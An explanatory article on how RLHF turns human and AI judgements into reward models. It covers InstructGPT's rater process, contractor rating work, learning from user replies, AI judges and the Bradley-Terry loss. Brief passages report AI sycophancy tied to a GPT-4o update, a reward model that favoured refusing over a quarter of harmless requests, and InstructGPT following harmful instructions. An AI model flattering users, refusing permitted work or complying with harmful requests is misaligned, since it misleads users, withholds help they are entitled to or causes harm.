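# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: How Human Judgements Become a Training Signal

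## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what problem does it solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. The method suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise but hard to define. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

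A backflip is such a task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two AI laboratories, taught one to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot began by moving at random. Every so often the software showed a person two clips of the robot's movements, each a second or two long, and the person picked the one that came closer to a backflip. After 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers made these choices themselves, but for most of the paper's standard tasks they hired contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

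There are two more familiar ways to tell a machine what to do. A person can demonstrate the movement for it to copy, but this suits the backflip poorly because nobody has a body like Hopper's. Or a programmer can write a formula that awards points for the right kind of movement. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours on a formula that multiplied the robot's backward roll by a factor that grew with its height and a few other quantities. The robot did flip, though the team thought it was much less elegant than the one that learned from human choices. For a backflip, then, learning from human choices brought a modest gain, taking less of a person's time and producing a better-looking flip. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two other examples that Christiano and colleagues give, it is unclear how anyone would write the formula at all.

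Because the person sets the goal, it can also differ from the one built into the environment. Enduro, an old Atari driving game, awards points for overtaking, but the same researchers used about 1,300 choices to train a program to drive level with the other cars.

### Why predicting text is not the same as following instructions

Much of what people want from a language model is like the backflip. They can recognize a helpful answer when they see one, but they can't write down a formula for it.

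A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the text that the model then produces is the response. Writing *x* for the prompt, *y* for a response of *T* tokens and π for the model, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

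$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token at position *t*, and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the tokens before it. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The whole response then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the user sends the same prompt a hundred times, about 36 of the responses will be this one. All the kinds of training described below change these probabilities.

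The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect text from the web, books and code, often between 5 and 50 trillion tokens according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on RLHF. They then repeatedly adjust the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A model that gets good at this learns a lot of grammar and many facts, but nothing in the procedure favours doing what a user asks.

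The results can be odd. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If someone asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well respond with more requests of the same sort, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because a web page that contains one such line could easily be a list of them. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike says GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

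More recent pretrained models behave similarly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model writes George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, and finally calendar entries and fragments of what looks like a search page. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training that included RLHF, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

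Both models had the fact but responded to the prompt differently, which is why OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI's further training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, which left limited room to teach the model anything new. Before that training, users could often get what they wanted from GPT-3 by wording the prompt carefully, for instance by making it look like a document in which the answer would naturally come next, but this left the work of finding the right wording to the user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and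 safely.

### From examples to judgements

One remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers further train a pretrained model to reproduce examples of good responses, which people have typically written for this purpose. The training task is still next-token prediction, but in the new training text a helpful answer follows each request. After SFT, the model usually answers questions it receives.

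SFT needs somebody to write every example, though, and good examples are slow and expensive to produce. Some qualities people care about are also hard to capture in an example. There is no single correct level of politeness, or tone for replying to somebody who is panicking about a presentation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make both points in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, and add that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

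To train on comparisons, developers use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A program tries an action, receives a number called a reward that measures how well the action went, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off and receives a positive reward while the room stays near the target temperature. Over many attempts, it learns when to do each, and might end up with the policy of heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

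In RLHF, the policy is the language model, and an action is a whole response. A thermometer can supply the reward for the thermostat, but no instrument measures whether an explanation of the moon landing would satisfy a six-year-old. A person could judge every response, and this might work for a short training run. But Christiano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for people to supply the reward directly.

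To learn the backflip, the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI. The person compared 900 pairs of clips, each clip a second and a half long. That comes to 45 minutes of footage, or roughly one per cent of what the robot did. A reward model scored the rest. Such a model is trained on people's comparisons to give each output a score that predicts which one people would prefer, and it can score as many outputs as training requires.

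### Once around the loop

One example prompt, which Lambert also uses, is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The policy starts as a language model that has been through SFT, and the developers keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model. They sample two responses from the policy. One explains that molecules in the air scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically physics. A rater, a person who judges responses for training, prefers the first, and this choice is recorded as one comparison. Raters do the same for thousands of other prompts. The developers then fit the reward model to all these comparisons, so that it tends to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. Next, the policy responds to a new batch of prompts without any raters involved.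 The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, while a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the reference model. The developers then sample new responses from the updated policy and send them to raters. Vague answers about the sky should now be rarer. Raters may instead have to choose between two correct explanations, one of them much longer than the single sentence requested, and these choices give the reward model information that the first round could not.

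The robot was trained in the same loop, but with clips of movement instead of written responses. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes three processes that ran in parallel rather than in separate rounds: the robot practised, a person compared clips, and the reward model (which the paper calls a reward predictor) kept updating on the person's choices. With language models, developers more often finish one step before starting the next, and may then repeat the sequence.

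As Leike and colleagues point out, the system learns the goal separately from the behaviour that achieves it. A rater's choice affects the policy only by changing the reward model, whose scores train the policy. This lets a small number of judgements guide a large amount of training. It also means that the policy learns the reward model's interpretation of the raters' choices, including its errors.

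### Where the method came from

Researchers were training programs on human judgements well before 2017. In W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system, which Lambert dates to 2008, people scored a program's actions and the program learned a reward from the scores. In work from 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons between shorter stretches, although a simulated judge supplied the answers in their experiments. Christiano and colleagues say they follow Akrour's basic approach and Wilson's way of asking for judgements. The earlier systems dealt with small problems and relied on hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead used deep neural networks, which learn their own features from data, for both the policy and the reward model. This allowed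 the method to handle Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of ways to move.

In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, training them to continue a text in a given style and to summarise. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues extended the work on summaries in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues built on both in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3. They extended the method from single tasks to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending, and their sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became the standard recipe. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who used its language models through their own software. It released ChatGPT later that year. OpenAI (2022) says that it trained the chatbot with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently, by having trainers write conversations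 in which they played both the user and the assistant.

RLHF is now one part of post-training, the series of steps that turns a pretrained model into a product. Lambert places it alongside SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that takes its reward from checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. AI models now make many of the comparisons that human raters once made, so the "human" in the name has become less literal.

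## Who judges the outputs, and how?

Paid raters make many of the judgements used in RLHF. Product users make others, often without knowing it, and AI models make many of the rest. Any of these judges can give feedback in several formats, from a single click to a rewritten answer, and the format affects how much a developer can learn from each judgement.

### Formats of judgement

The pairwise comparisons used to train the robot to do a backflip also work for text. Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on responses from various language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is always good to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's response. The resulting comparison does not record the reason,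 which could have been the correct name, the fuller answer or the advice to check.

Christiano and colleagues let raters pick the better of two clips, mark them as equally good, or mark them as impossible to compare. Their software counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that raters could not compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Comparing text usually takes longer because the rater has to read it.

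Ranking several responses at once saves some of this reading. A ranking of *K* responses contains a comparison for every possible pair:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. To rank four, the rater reads only those four responses, whereas six separate comparisons would require reading twelve. However, the six comparisons from a ranking carry less information than six unrelated ones because they share a prompt, a rater and the same four responses.

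In another format, the rater gives each response a number, commonly from 1 to 7. These ratings record how much better one response is than another, which a comparison does not. A thumbs up or thumbs down is a rating with only two levels. Giving one takes so little effort that a company can put the buttons under every response, but it doesn't show how the response compares with others the model might have written.

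Written corrections provide the most information but take raters the most work. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that raters could edit responses to improve them or write critiques, and concede that comparisons are not necessarily the most efficient format. A developer can use an edited response as an example for SFT, or as the preferred response in a comparison with the original.

Comparisons nevertheless became the standard, largely because people are inconsistent when they give scores. Christiano and colleagues say they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They report no measurement of this, but a simple example shows how the problem can arise. Suppose one rater gives two explanations of why the sky is blue a 6 and a 5, and a stricter rater gives the same two a 4 and a 2. Both raters prefer the first explanation, but if the developers pool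 the scores, its 4 from the strict rater is lower than the second explanation's 5 from the lenient one. A model that learns from the raw scores therefore receives contradictory information, even though the two raters' comparisons agree.

The researchers tested whether comparisons make learning easier for the reward model. They replaced people with software that knew the true number of points each clip had earned. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from points, probably because the point totals varied so much. On Atari games, where they had reduced the points to little more than a plus or minus sign, neither approach was consistently better. The advantage therefore depends on the task, and none of these experiments involved text.

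Unlike a rating, a comparison also doesn't show whether either output is good. If both explanations of the sky are wrong, the judge still picks one as the better answer, so developers often collect ratings or answers to yes/no questions alongside the comparisons.

### InstructGPT's forty raters

InstructGPT is the best documented case of a developer collecting all this for a language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several responses to the same prompt and wrote responses to delicate requests. The researchers looked for people whose flags and rankings matched their own at least 75% of the time and whose written responses averaged 6 out of 7, but treated these as soft limits. They also asked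 candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech, since the law prevented hiring by demographic group.

The raters then contributed to two of the three datasets that Ouyang and colleagues used for training:

| Purpose | Prompts | Written by raters | Sent by customers | What raters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
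| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Raters had to write most of the early prompts, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Once OpenAI had a first version that could follow instructions, customers supplied most of the prompts. OpenAI didn't need raters for the final row because the reward model scored those responses.

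The rater first gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it had failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked all the responses to that prompt, and the researchers encouraged ties between responses that seemed about equally good. Each prompt produced 6 to 36 comparisons, so 33,207 prompts would yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million, before the researchers dropped the ties.

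OpenAI also wrote guidelines telling raters to prefer responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Under these guidelines, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good response corrects the premise, and a response that calls the matter unclear is misleading. Responses also shouldn't assume that "football" means American football. For borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

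Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and OpenAI prioritised them differently at different stages. It told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluation. Evaluators could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. Suppose a user asks for a convincing scam email, and one response writes it while the other declines. Raters would favour the scam email under the training guidelines but the refusal under the evaluation guidelines. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. They also say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow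 instructions even when the result could cause harm.

Smaller instructions may also have affected the model's responses. The researchers had told raters to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved.

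### How often raters agree

OpenAI screened the raters who produced the training data, and they agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. It also hired a separate group, without screening them, to check whether people who had contributed nothing to training would like the results. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the screening test did not produce higher agreement.

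To interpret 72.6%, remember that two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability *p*. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.726 when *p* is about 0.84, so the agreement rate is what we would expect from raters who each pick the better response about five times in six. But the calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, and many disagreements are about taste. One rater may want a short explanation of the sky and another a thorough one, and neither is wrong. Expertise doesn't remove disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues note that in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

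Christiano and colleagues offer a different check on human judgement, because their standard tasks had a true score that the people could not see. They compared human choices with those of software that always picked the higher-scoring clip. On the simulated robot tasks, human choices ranged from half as useful as the software's to equally useful, except on one task where they were clearly more useful. For that task, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant stood upright, and this guided its learning better than the score did. On most Atari games, the software roughly matched the human results with 40% fewer choices. The researchers suggest several possible causes for the gap, including mistakes and inconsistency between contractors working on the same run.

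For InstructGPT, only one person judged most comparisons, because a second opinion would have cost more, so the training data rarely showed where raters disagreed. If 60% of people would prefer the short explanation of the sky to the long one, a single rater's choice records which one that rater preferred, but not how divided people would be.

It also makes who the raters are matter more. Of the nineteen who answered a voluntary survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so these figures are only a rough guide. Around 96% of the data was in English, and raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak.

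The preferences of the researchers and customers counted as well as those of the raters. The researchers wrote the guidelines and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Customers chose the prompts, and OpenAI had drawn those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe InstructGPT as trained to match the preferences of a specific group of people, and do not claim that this group was the right one. Raters saw only the prompt, so they had to guess what its author wanted without knowing where the response would appear.

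### Rating work in 2025 and 2026

The workforce has since grown far beyond 40 people and spread across many firms. An internal document describes OpenAI projects that can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026).

The firms that supply raters learn a good deal about what their clients are building. This became a problem for Scale AI in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company and hired its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and that Google planned to do the same, amid concerns that Meta might learn about its rivals' projects.

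Pay varies widely. In early 2025, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, described a journalist who took rating jobs through the platform Outlier, where most projects paid her $17 to $20 an hour. She worked mostly in half-hour blocks, reading anonymised chats with products such as ChatGPT and rating the responses against a list of criteria. Some OpenAI work pays more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. These individual reports cannot establish an average or a trend.

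The evidence for a move towards specialists is stronger. InstructGPT's raters generally skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked. That is harder to do when people regularly ask a model for legal or medical advice, and when its mistakes may be too subtle for a layperson to notice. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) reports that Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits people to train AI, pays doctors and lawyers for this work. It also cites reports that OpenAI has used former investment bankers and students from the Juilliard conservatory in New York. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Casilli, reproduces a newspaper report on the thousands of people who rate and correct responses for Google through outside firms, in fields from medicine to astrophysics. One group of Google's raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according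 to Slashdot's summary of a 2025 investigation in the magazine WIRED. Their expertise did not protect them when 200 contractors lost their jobs that September.

Some raters come from fields where jobs are scarce. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, who spent four to five months looking for entry-level media work in Canada before she became a trainer for Grok, xAI's chatbot.

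The best recent view of the work comes from leaked documents about an OpenAI programme called Project Lily, which Cox (2026) made public in September in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Hundreds of contractors read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, each contractor summarises what the user was trying to do, then critiques several possible responses and rates them from 1 to 7. OpenAI's aims for the project include less flattery, fewer emojis and a more restrained tone. The contractors also see a summary of the user's past conversations, which gives them some of the context that InstructGPT's raters lacked. They use a seven-point scale, as raters did in 2022, but they are now adjusting the tone of a product with more than 900 million users.

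A week after the first report, Cox wrote that some contractors had been using AI to do this work. Two of the three OpenAI contractors he interviewed said people had lost their jobs over it, and one of them called it the quickest way to get fired. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told him its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

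Catching contractors who use AI is hard. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects check other contractors' work, but according to an internal document, they are not supposed to use AI detection software because it is unreliable. They look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and work that arrives suspiciously fast. These signs are weak because a careful human writer may like dashes, and someone who copies a 5 into every box leaves no prose to inspect. The number of dismissals and the share of ratings that came from AI are not public.

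When a contractor secretly pastes a response into a chatbot, the developer pays for a human judgement but records an AI's output as one, with no way to separate it from the real human judgements. This is a problem even though developers use AI models as judges themselves, because in those cases they choose the model, write its instructions and can test the results.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. The contractor doubted that this made much difference. A rough calculation supports them, up to a point. If honest raters pick the better response 84% of the time, as in the example above, and 5% of raters deliberately reverse their choices, the overall figure falls to about 80%:

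$$0.95 \times 0.84 + 0.05 \times 0.16 \approx 0.81$$

With the unrounded value of *p*, the result is 0.80. A reward model can still learn from data like this. The saboteur would do more damage as one of only a few specialists judging, say, legal advice, because honest colleagues could not outvote them.

### What users reveal

Unlike hired raters, users know what they wanted. They also far outnumber raters and work for free. A company can collect their judgements through feedback buttons, or occasionally show them two responses and ask which is better, which produces an ordinary comparison. Most users never click, though, and those who do may not be typical. Users may also rate a response highly because it agrees with them, which contributed to OpenAI's problems with a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

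Users also judge outputs, unprompted, in their next messages. For example, someone who asks for one sentence about the blue sky and receives three paragraphs might reply "I said one sentence". In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) tried to train a reward model entirely on such replies, without hiring people to compare responses. They took the replies from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

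The researchers first used an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort 10,000 replies by whether they expressed an opinion of the previous response. About 82% expressed none, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. People complain about a chatbot's mistakes far more often than they thank it for getting something right. The researchers also read a sample themselves and found that most of the neutral replies were new requests.

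To turn the replies into training data, the researchers had the same AI model sort each one into one of five levels: explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, which the researchers took as a sign of interest. To get more positive examples, they reclassified about 12,000 neutral replies that were close to a positive one on the same topic. They then discarded everything still marked neutral, which left about 186,000 responses, each with a level from 1 to 4.

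These are ratings of single responses, so the reward model learns to predict a level. For a given response, it estimates the probability that the level *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these to 1:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the response scores 2.6, between a response that drew a correction and one that drew a follow-up question.

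The first results were mixed. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can choose the factually better response despite distractions such as length and style. On its hard portion, the larger version was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, another widely used test, it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight. Peng and colleagues suggest that it resists distractions because users tend to complain about long, wrong answers. With the number of examples held constant, models also did better when the data came from ten times as many people, an advantage that a team of 40 raters cannot match.

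Users' judgements can also be wrong in a predictable direction. People who ask for something dangerous often complain when they are refused, even though the refusal was correct. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such complaints and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the final dataset. On a test where the right choice is to refuse, the smaller version of their model was correct 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them.

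However, the corrections reduced the reward model's accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on ordinary requests, where the right choice is to help. Before the corrections, the model favoured helping almost regardless of the request. They made it better overall, but it then chose the refusal for more than a quarter of harmless requests. Users' complaints contained little usable information about when to refuse, so a few hundred corrections from an AI model largely determined when the reward model favoured refusal.

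Some of the other steps also have little evidence behind them. A person may ask a follow-up question out of interest, but may equally ask one because the first answer was confusing. To check the reclassified neutral replies, the researchers read 20 of them and found that 18 supported their approach.

### AI models as judges

AI feedback takes the person out of the individual judgement. A model receives a prompt, two responses and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the response less likely to help someone cause harm. It also receives a question with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose that, for the next token, it gives "A" a probability of 0.56 and "B" a probability of 0.14, with the remaining 0.30 spread over other tokens. Only the two answers matter, so software rescales them to sum to 1:

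$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{0.56}{0.56 + 0.14} = 0.8$$

The label for this pair is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A single rater's choice would have given one response 1 and the other 0, so the AI label can show that a case is close. This helps only if the model's probabilities reflect real uncertainty.

The order in which an AI judge sees two responses can influence its result. To reduce this effect, a developer can ask again with the responses swapped and average the two results. If a response receives 0.8 the first time and 0.7 after the swap, its average is 0.75. The developer then trains a reward model on these labels, as it would on human comparisons.

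Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The "constitution" was a short list of principles that people wrote in ordinary language. The researchers still used human comparisons to teach the model to be helpful, but they replaced human labels with AI labels for harmlessness. A rule that would have gone into the guidelines for InstructGPT's raters now went directly to a model, which could apply it to many thousands of pairs without getting tired or bored.

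A year later Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared the two sources of labels in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one model to summarise text using human labels and another using AI labels. People preferred each model's summaries to those of an SFT model about 70% of the time, and chose the two models' summaries equally often when comparing them directly. Summarising suits an AI judge because everything it needs to check the summary is in the original text. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where the judge would need to know something that the responses don't contain.

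A checklist offers more control than a single principle. Nieman Lab's journalist describes checking whether a cover letter used the experience that the job description asked for, whether it made grammatical sense and whether it had the right tone. A developer could give the same three checks to a model, with weights to reflect their importance:

| Check | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the relevant experience | 3 | Yes |
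| Has the right tone | 2 | No |
| Makes grammatical sense | 1 | Yes |

The letter earns 3 + 1 = 4 points out of 6, or about 0.67. A letter that had the right tone and good grammar but left out the relevant experience would earn 3 out of 6 and lose. The developer can use the score directly as a reward or turn the two totals into a comparison. A checklist also shows why a response lost, which a simple choice between A and B does not. But it can reward only what somebody thought to write down, and the weights are still a human judgement. If tone had a weight of 4 and experience a weight of 1, the other letter would win.

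An AI judge needs testing, but the tests can be small. Peng and colleagues read 200 of the replies that gpt-oss-120b had sorted and found that it identified positive and negative ones accurately, except mainly for complaints about correct refusals. They then used the same model to decide which refusals had been correct, so any consistent error it makes about refusals would affect both the original sorting and the correction.

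Human and AI judgements are also becoming harder to separate. According to Slashdot, documents that WIRED saw suggest that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, was using people's ratings to train a system to rate responses automatically. The raters' choices would then keep influencing the automatic ratings after the raters had gone. AI can also assist raters without replacing them. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), for example, a model writes critiques to help raters spot errors in code.

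### What developers disclose

Companies now say little about the mix of people and AI models that judges their products. According to IBTimes Australia, 404 Media asked OpenAI whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their conversations, and OpenAI did not answer directly. It later pointed to a page on its website which says that humans may review content to "improve model performance." The company says it first uses software to remove names, addresses and similar details from conversations, and acknowledges that the software can miss some. The setting that makes conversations available for training is on by default for users of its free, Plus and Pro plans.

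Anthropic told 404 Media that people also review real conversations to improve its models, but only those of users who have turned on a setting that allows it. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the investigation, reports this and adds that Anthropic first removes account identifiers such as email addresses. It also notes that the leaked OpenAI material does not identify which model the contractors were helping to train.

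These statements are mainly about privacy. They show that people still read and judge responses, but not how many judgements come from people and how many from AI, how often the two agree, or which judgement is used when they disagree. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published the number of prompts, extracts from the guidelines and how often raters agreed.

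## How do comparisons become a reward score?

A comparison records only which of two responses a rater preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. To get that number, developers assume that every response has a score, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring response. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

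$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a clear explanation of why the sky is blue scores 1.2 and a vague one scores 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the clear explanation 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

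### Learning from one choice

Nobody knows the scores in advance, so training looks for scores that would make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a quantity to minimise, called the loss:

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

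Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>*w*</sub> is the response the rater preferred and *y*<sub>*l*</sub> is the other one. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the clear explanation, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.31. If the rater chose the vague one, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.31. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every comparison.

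To see which way each score moves, let *p* be the predicted probability that the rater prefers A, and let *t* be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which it falls fastest:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_A} = t - p \qquad\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_B} = -(t - p)$$

A's score moves in proportion to *t* − *p*, the difference between what happened and what the model predicted, and B's score moves equally far in the opposite direction. When the rater chooses the clear explanation, *t* − *p* is 0.27. With a step size of 0.1, the clear explanation's score rises from 1.2 to 1.227 and the vague explanation's score falls from 0.2 to 0.173, which raises the prediction to 74.2%. When the rater chooses the vague explanation, the less likely choice, *t* − *p* is −0.73. The scores then move almost three times as far, to 1.127 and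 0.273, and the prediction drops to 70.1%.

The same rule covers judgements that are not all-or-nothing. A tie sets *t* to 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. An AI label of 0.8 for the clear explanation would push them slightly further apart, because 0.8 is a little above the current prediction.

Large gaps cause trouble when raters make mistakes. With a gap of 5, the model gives the lower-scoring response only a 0.7% chance, so a rater who clicks the wrong button produces a loss of 5.0. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people have a constant chance of error, however obvious the right choice is. They therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time:

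$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

The chance of the wrong click then rises to 5.6%, and its loss falls to 2.9.

### A language model with a single output

In practice, training adjusts the network that produces the scores rather than each score separately, so one comparison also changes the scores of similar responses, including ones no rater has seen.

The network usually starts as a language model. A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, its representation of the text, and a final layer converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the final layer and replace it with one that produces a single number. They feed in the prompt and the whole response, and take the representation at the last token, when the network has processed everything before it. The new layer multiplies each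 number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \, h_i(x, y)$$

The representation *h* contains 4,096 numbers in Meta's LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu, Shi and Sun. If *h* had only three numbers, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, a response with the representation (0.5, −1, 2) would score 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.2, and one with (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) would score 0.2. Training usually changes both the weights and the rest of the network.

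A language model already contains much of what a reward model needs. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze reward models and trained a small classifier on their representations to detect six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On the easier version of this test, the best reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) averaged 79.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, averaged 75.2%.

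The choice of starting model can matter more than its size. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models. Those based on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than Llama-based reward models ten times as large.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from an SFT model with 6 billion parameters. They used a reward model of this size even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computing power and because training a larger one could be unstable.

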